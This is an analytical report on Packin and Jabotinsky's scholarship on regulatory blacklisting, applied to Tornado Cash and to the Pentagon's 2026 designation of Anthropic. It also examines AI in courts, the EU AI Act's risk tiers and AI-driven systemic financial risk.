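Tornado Cash is a "mixer", software that pools cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blacklisted it for allegedly helping to launder more than $7 billion. Packin and Jabotinsky are most willing to accept blacklisting when the ground is a breach of the law, as it was in this case.

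Tornado Cash runs on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that execute automatically, and it still processed more than $2 million the day after it was blacklisted. Someone also used it to send small, unrequested sums to celebrities, including the talk show host Jimmy Fallon. This exposed the recipients to possible criminal liability until the government said it would not punish them.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, crypto users funded by the exchange Coinbase argued that OFAC had no power to put the Tornado Cash software on its sanctions list. The case was still open when Packin and Jabotinsky wrote. In November 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users. The statute behind the sanctions lets the government block foreign "property", and the court held that smart contracts which nobody can alter, own or keep others from using are not property.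 The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025. A month later, the trial court declared the listing unlawful and permanently barred its enforcement.

The distinction between illegal and unethical conduct does not help explain this result. OFAC had a good reason to act, since laundering stolen funds is a crime, but it chose a target that could not respond. A blacklist works because the target fears for its reputation and credit and can change its behaviour, and unalterable code can do neither. Packin and Jabotinsky say in a footnote that the sanction "might not prove to be very effective" for this reason, and they also ask who has the authority to blacklist. But their recommendations address neither point, though a first step might have been to check whether the target can comply.

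Their advice to go after individuals held up better. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but it could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

### Chilling effects, industry and fair warning

Packin and Jabotinsky also object that regulators who feel an urgent need to regulate a technology may overuse bans and blacklists and scare people away from useful innovation. Regulators may also act before the industry, which usually understands the technology better, has had time to suggest its own solutions. Packin makes a related point in Zicklin News' *High-Wire Act* (2025), attributing regulators' slowness to limited resources, weaker technical expertise and the speed of private innovation.

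The chilling effect is plausible, but Packin and Jabotinsky discuss it in only two short paragraphs and offer no measurements. Companies do know more than regulators, as the second objection holds, but they also profit from weak rules, and OpenAI added its age check in Italy only after the Garante intervened. It seems sensible to ask the industry how a rule could work, but much less so to let it decide whether there should be one.

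Their main procedural recommendation is that regulators publish the criteria for blacklisting in advance, in a form firms can challenge. Before announcing a listing, they say, a regulator should tell the firm how to avoid it, for example by dropping a line of business or appointing a senior compliance officer. They see blacklisting without such rules as a form of "regulation by enforcement", in which firms learn the rule when the regulator punishes someone for breaking it. They also apply a seven-factor Supreme Court test from 1963, find four factors typically present, and conclude that blacklisting is a punishment, which requires due process under American constitutional law.

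Advance warning can weaken deterrence. If the firm in the illustration knows it will be warned first, it can take the 10 million and stop when the letter arrives, at an expected cost close to zero. A money launderer who gets a warning can move the money. Packin and Jabotinsky recognise a similar trade-off in a footnote, where they note that an easy way off a list encourages firms to reform but makes them less afraid of being listed. Their advice is good for lawful conduct that officials dislike, but it could defeat the purpose when applied to crimes, and they do not clearly limit it to lawful conduct.

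### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, blacklisted Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Packin and Jabotinsky's article predates the dispute, so applying their framework to it is this report's interpretation.

The Department of War had been using Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but it wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he would designate it a supply chain risk unless it agreed within three days. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred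 defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

Trump's order banned government use of Anthropic's products, while Hegseth's blacklisted the company, a method that works through third parties. Packin and Jabotinsky describe that method as a way to reach parties abroad, but Anthropic is an American company, and the government could simply have stopped buying from it. Anthropic's offence was refusing a contract term, which is not illegal. That makes its case similar to TikTok's, for which Packin and Jabotinsky would require clear expectations and a chance to adjust.

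Hegseth told Anthropic exactly how to avoid the listing and gave it a deadline. An ultimatum like this would satisfy a rule that only required regulators to tell a firm how to stay off a list. The demand for public criteria that firms can challenge beforehand is the part of the recommendation that would have protected Anthropic. Hegseth had announced in January that AI contracts must allow any lawful use, but that fell far short of a rule that a supplier who refuses is a security risk.

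The implicit sanctions were potentially much larger than the lost contract, which was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic made these forecasts while asking for emergency relief, so they may be high. Trade associations also objected to the determination, arguing that it imposed significant compliance burdens and harmed the broader technology sector (*Trade Associations Amicus Brief*, 2026).

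The threat did not deter Anthropic, though the company knew that the probability of punishment was close to 100 per cent. It told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Becker's model fits this decision if principles count as a benefit, but then it fits almost any decision after the fact and does little to help a regulator predict one.

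The government had used two different statutes, and the courts disagreed about the result. The California court set aside the designation under the first statute on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a hearing before acting. It also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once the department was running it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

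On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second, broader statute. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the majority's reasoning that a supply chain risk requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so it could build in limits that the department did not want, even without a backdoor. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" this.

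That argument fits neither of Packin and Jabotinsky's two grounds. They regard blacklisting as a punishment, and both grounds concern something the target has done. The majority treated the designation as a precaution against something a supplier might do later. A precaution can be justified even if the supplier is blameless, but it is easier to abuse, since almost any software company could change its product in the next version. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking designation. This is the chilling effect that Packin and Jabotinsky worried about, except that it would discourage safety restrictions rather than innovation.

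The courts also disagreed about whether the department had to warn Anthropic before acting. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the urgency of the matter allowed the department to act first and hear from the company afterwards. It considered any error in skipping the notice required by the statute harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change the Secretary's mind. Packin and Jabotinsky's recommendation supports hearing from a company before acting. The timing matters because the department had already told contractors to stay away by the time Anthropic could respond, and a later correction can't fully undo the damage to a firm's reputation.

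On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

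## AI in courts and finance and the EU AI Act, 2025 and 2026

In *AI in the Courtroom*, Jabotinsky and Lavi (2025) argue that legal systems should reject some uses of AI outright, whatever the safeguards, including replacing litigators or judges in court. A year earlier, Packin and Jabotinsky had criticised bans, doubting that they change how companies behave. The two positions are consistent, at least for judges, because a state can keep AI off its own bench without having to deter anyone.

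### What to leave to lawyers and judges

Jabotinsky and Lavi see many ways for AI to assist lawyers and judges. It can help lawyers with due diligence (checking a company's affairs before a deal), legal analysis, advice and predicting court rulings. In technology-assisted review, lawyers typically mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software sorts the rest. For judges, AI can estimate at sentencing how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Jabotinsky and Lavi expect such tools to make courts more efficient, lower the cost of legal services and broaden access to justice.

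Jabotinsky and Lavi discuss five concerns: safety and accuracy, transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy. Precautions can reduce all of these to some degree, so these concerns are not the main reasons for a fixed boundary. They argue that decisions based solely on past data hold back the development of the law, and that automating representation and judgment in state courts undermines the legitimacy of the legal system. They also make a Kantian argument that automation treats the parties as means rather than ends, which diminishes their autonomy and dignity.

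The line between supporting a judge and replacing one is not always clear. Jabotinsky and Lavi ask whether to allow RoboJudges that "suggest penalties to human judges" based on similar cases. These would not replace the judge, because a person would still decide the case. The reoffending scores that they list among AI's supporting uses are similar, except that they give the judge a probability instead of a number of months.

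In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a suggested sentence that judges almost always adopt is a decision, even though a judge signs it.

Courts are already working in this middle ground. Herbert Dixon Jr., a retired judge of the District of Columbia's Superior Court, says in the ABA Journal that judges routinely use AI to summarise documents, make timelines and draft opinions and administrative orders. *JudgeGPT* (2026), on courts' use of AI in Brazil, China and the United States, covers Chinese systems that draft judgments. The distinction Jabotinsky and Sarel drew for scholars between assistance and delegation would be useful here. Using AI to help word a decision the judge has already made is assistance, but asking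 it which side should win is delegation.

### Do the reasons still hold?

The argument about past data is strong against a tool that averages earlier sentences. If courts have long given about 24 months for an offence, the tool will keep recommending about 24 months after opinion has changed, and each sentence that follows its advice adds to the data supporting the same number. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* calls this danger "technological-legal lock-in" in its title.

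Large language models in late 2026 can do more than average past data. When asked, they can argue for departing from precedent as well as for following it. It remains doubtful whether they can identify when the law ought to change. Research described by Bar-Ilan University finds that language models apply legal rules much more rigidly than people do. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents makes little difference, and certain prompts help only somewhat. This supports Jabotinsky and Lavi's conclusion, though the problem is rigid use of rules rather than reliance on old statistics. Rigidity can also be an advantage, since a party whom judges tend to dislike may be better off with a judge who applies the rules strictly.

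Davis (2022), in *Of Robolawyers and Robojudges*, draws the line elsewhere. He distinguishes abduction, roughly common-sense inference to the best explanation, from purposive reasoning, or forming ends of one's own. He predicts that AI will get much better at the first but not the second, and so might welcome robot lawyers while resisting robot judges. The distinction fits the two jobs, since a client tells the lawyer what to aim for, whereas a judge with an unclear statute must often work out what the law is meant to achieve. But his position depends on a forecast about AI's capabilities, unlike Jabotinsky and Lavi's argument from dignity.

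Jabotinsky and Lavi's case against AI litigators is the weaker half of their article. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Many of these people would be choosing between an AI and no help at all. A ban would do little for their autonomy, and it would work against the access to justice that Jabotinsky and Lavi hope for. Governments might use cheap software as an excuse to stop paying for human lawyers. That is a serious worry, but a right to a human lawyer would address it better than a ban on AI litigators.

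Judges are different because they exercise public power over people who have not agreed to it. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that the legal system should be willing to accept an AI judge's opinions if expert readers who don't know who wrote them find them as persuasive as those of good human judges. Models may now be able to pass this test in many routine cases. Passing would show that an opinion is well argued, but not who had the authority to issue it or who must answer for a mistake. Better models therefore weaken the objections about accuracy much more than the one about legitimacy.

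The objection also has limits, which Jabotinsky and Lavi partly acknowledge by directing it at state courts. In arbitration, the parties choose their decision-maker by contract. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing each result. If both sides consent, it is hard to argue that using it violates their autonomy. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy (2026) also focus on legitimacy in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, while calling large language models a "game changer" for what AI can do in professional work.

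### When people trust the algorithm

Keeping a human judge helps only if the judge is willing to overrule the machine. In unpublished work with Eyal Sagi, her co-author on the Basel study, Jabotinsky claims that people's trust in algorithms can make bias worse. Whether it does depends on how biased the person would have been without the tool. In a simple model,

bias in the decision = *w* × (algorithm's bias) + (1 − *w*) × (judge's bias)

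where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the judge gives to the algorithm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool adds two months to the sentences of one ethnic group and the judge alone would add one. Raising *w* from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the gap from 1.2 months to 1.8. If the judge alone would have added three months, the same increase in trust would shrink the gap.

Judges can also trust a tool selectively, which produces biased results even when the tool is unbiased. If a tool wrongly flags 10 of every 100 harmless defendants as dangerous in each of two groups, a judge who acts on 90 per cent of the warnings about one group and 60 per cent of those about the other will wrongly detain nine of every 100 harmless defendants in the first group and six in the second. Testing the software would not reveal this disparity, because it comes from the judge.

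The experimental evidence for these effects is mixed. In survey experiments in the Netherlands, citizens did not follow algorithmic advice more than advice from human experts. Participants in one experiment with 904 people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, but this was equally true whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. Civil servants did not show this pattern in a further experiment with 1,345 participants, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system had made them more alert to it. So trust in algorithms can worsen bias, as Jabotinsky and Sagi claim, but it isn't clear that people generally trust algorithms more than they trust experts. Some people distrust algorithms even when they perform better, which can preserve human bias.

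### How the EU AI Act sorts uses by risk

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is one of the first general laws on artificial intelligence, as Almada (2024) notes in *The EU AI Act*, in a chapter on its implications for finance. The duties it imposes depend mainly on what people use a system for. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, but their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Lighter duties cover disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most other uses carry few duties or none.

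AI systems that help judicial authorities research facts and law and apply the law to a case are high-risk under the EU AI Act. Recital 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*, cites "potential biases, errors and opacity" as reasons. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and the parties' submissions, identifies the relevant law and drafts a judgment. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from published judgments, are not high-risk.

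The recital adds that "final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", which is close to Jabotinsky and Lavi's position. However, recitals explain a law without creating duties, and the Act's list of banned practices does not include automated judging. The high-risk entry on justice also covers tools for judges and for alternative dispute resolution, but not tools for litigants' lawyers or an AI that replaces a litigator, which Jabotinsky and Lavi would forbid.

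In finance, the list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. It also covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must assign trained people to oversee it and must assess its effect on fundamental rights. A rejected applicant can generally ask what part the system played in the decision. A model that scores companies, prices car insurance or trades shares is not on the list, though other financial rules apply to it.

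Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* points out that banks have used credit scoring models for decades and that the EU AI Act adds another layer to existing rules, with several independent regulators. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the European Banking Authority compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions.

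The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans took effect in February 2025. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the date given in the New York State Bar Association's *The Impact of the EU AI Act*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including courts, credit scoring and insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

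### Her view of the Act

Jabotinsky's direct comments on the EU AI Act are brief. Packin and Jabotinsky mention it in a footnote as a framework for developing and regulating AI, but do not assess it. They treat it as having passed in December 2023, when negotiators had only reached a political agreement.

In *AI in the Courtroom*, Jabotinsky and Lavi review existing regulation and conclude that some uses of AI are unacceptable even with precautions and safeguards. This implies a criticism of how the Act treats courts, because its requirements for high-risk systems are precautions and safeguards. If automated judgment violates a litigant's dignity, documenting the system and testing its accuracy do not remove the violation.

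The best argument against a ban is that the Act already requires the most important safeguard. Institutions must assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. In a court, these could be the judges who use the system. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines this arrangement, in which a judge reviews each output and decides whether to follow, override or disregard it. A ban would add little if judges really did this, and it could discourage courts from using tools that help them with long files.

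The reply depends on the quality of the review, so Jabotinsky and Sagi's point about trust applies here too. The legislators anticipated this problem, and the Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But awareness is hard to check. A court could learn more by recording how often its judges depart from the system's drafts, and for which litigants. If judges hardly ever depart from the drafts, they may not really be overseeing the system.

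Enforcement against courts is another weak point. A company that breaches the duties for high-risk AI can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage partly addresses Packin and Jabotinsky's complaint that big firms treat fines as a cost of doing business. But each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies, so a court that neglects its duties may face no fine.

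### AI and systemic risk

Jabotinsky has written a good deal about both systemic risk and AI, but her published work addresses the two together only indirectly. Packin and Jabotinsky list robo-advisors, which recommend or manage investments, among their examples of AI that now takes part in decisions. Jabotinsky and Sarel note that some Wall Street banks restricted employees' use of ChatGPT in early 2023. Wang (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act is here, what's next?* that by June 2026 regulators were openly treating AI as core banking infrastructure rather than an experiment.

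In *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires argue that the Act's idea of high risk leaves out financial systemic risk. They wrote about the Commission's proposal, but the criticism still applies to the high-risk list in the final law. They reject two possible justifications for this omission: technology neutrality, the principle that the law should address a risk in the same way whatever technology causes it, and proportionality, the principle that rules should burden firms no more than the danger warrants. They also reject the claim that existing or proposed macroprudential rules, which protect the financial system as a whole, already cover the danger.

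Sorting AI by individual use can miss the risk that many banks make the same mistake at once. Suppose five banks each use a model with a 5 per cent chance of overlooking a flaw in a popular type of loan. If the models fail independently, the chance that all five banks miss the flaw is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If all five use the same model, the chance is 5 per cent. The expected number of banks that miss the flaw is the same in both cases. An inspector who tested each bank's system separately would also find the same error rate, so the tests would not measure the danger of sharing a model.

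The final Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, to mean large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The definition is broad enough that it could include harm to the financial system, but a trading or credit model far below the threshold could also cause such harm if enough firms used it. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, lets authorities oversee technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend. This helps with outages and cyberattacks, but less with banks making the same bad decision while their systems are working normally.

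A 2025 report by Stephen Cecchetti, Robin Lumsdaine and two co-authors describes several ways AI could destabilize the financial system. They wrote it for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors such risks. If a few suppliers provide most of the AI, a failure at one can disrupt many firms. If firms use similar models, they may misjudge a risk in the same way and sell the same assets at once. Automated trading can speed up such a sale before people have time to intervene. Users may trust systems too much after a run of good results, and supervisors find opaque systems hard to monitor. Models trained on past data may also fail in a crisis unlike any before it. Jabotinsky and Lavi raise a similar objection to RoboJudges.

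Jabotinsky's work on supervision is consistent with parts of this. In their study of crypto markets, she and Sarel attributed instability partly to an externality. A bank that picks the most popular AI model also creates an externality, because it gains from a good product while the harm from added uniformity falls on others. In her dissertation, Jabotinsky warned that a single supervisor's mistakes can go unnoticed, which is also an argument against using a single model across the whole banking sector.

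Jabotinsky differs from Cecchetti and his colleagues on remedies. Their proposals include circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Jabotinsky and Sarel considered halts for crypto but warned about their timing. That warning applies less to share trading, where exchanges can stop the market and have done so for years. Jabotinsky's wait-and-see approach to cryptocurrencies would also be risky for AI models. By the time the danger showed up in prices, many banks might already depend on the same supplier and find it slow and expensive to leave.

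The main concern of her dissertation, how information reaches the people who can act on it, applies directly to shared models and the speed of automated trading, though her published work does not deal with either. Under the Act, existing financial supervisors generally oversee banks' high-risk AI, while the Commission's AI Office oversees the general-purpose models on which those systems may run. One authority may therefore know that a model has a flaw while another knows which banks rely on it. In Israel, where different authorities supervise banks and securities, a joint interministerial team examined AI in finance and published its final report in December 2025 (Bank of Israel's *בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי* (2025), "Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector"). Jabotinsky accepted separate authorities on the condition that they talk to one another. For AI, they would at least have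 to share a record of which firms use which models, because a bank can't see how many of its rivals use the same one.
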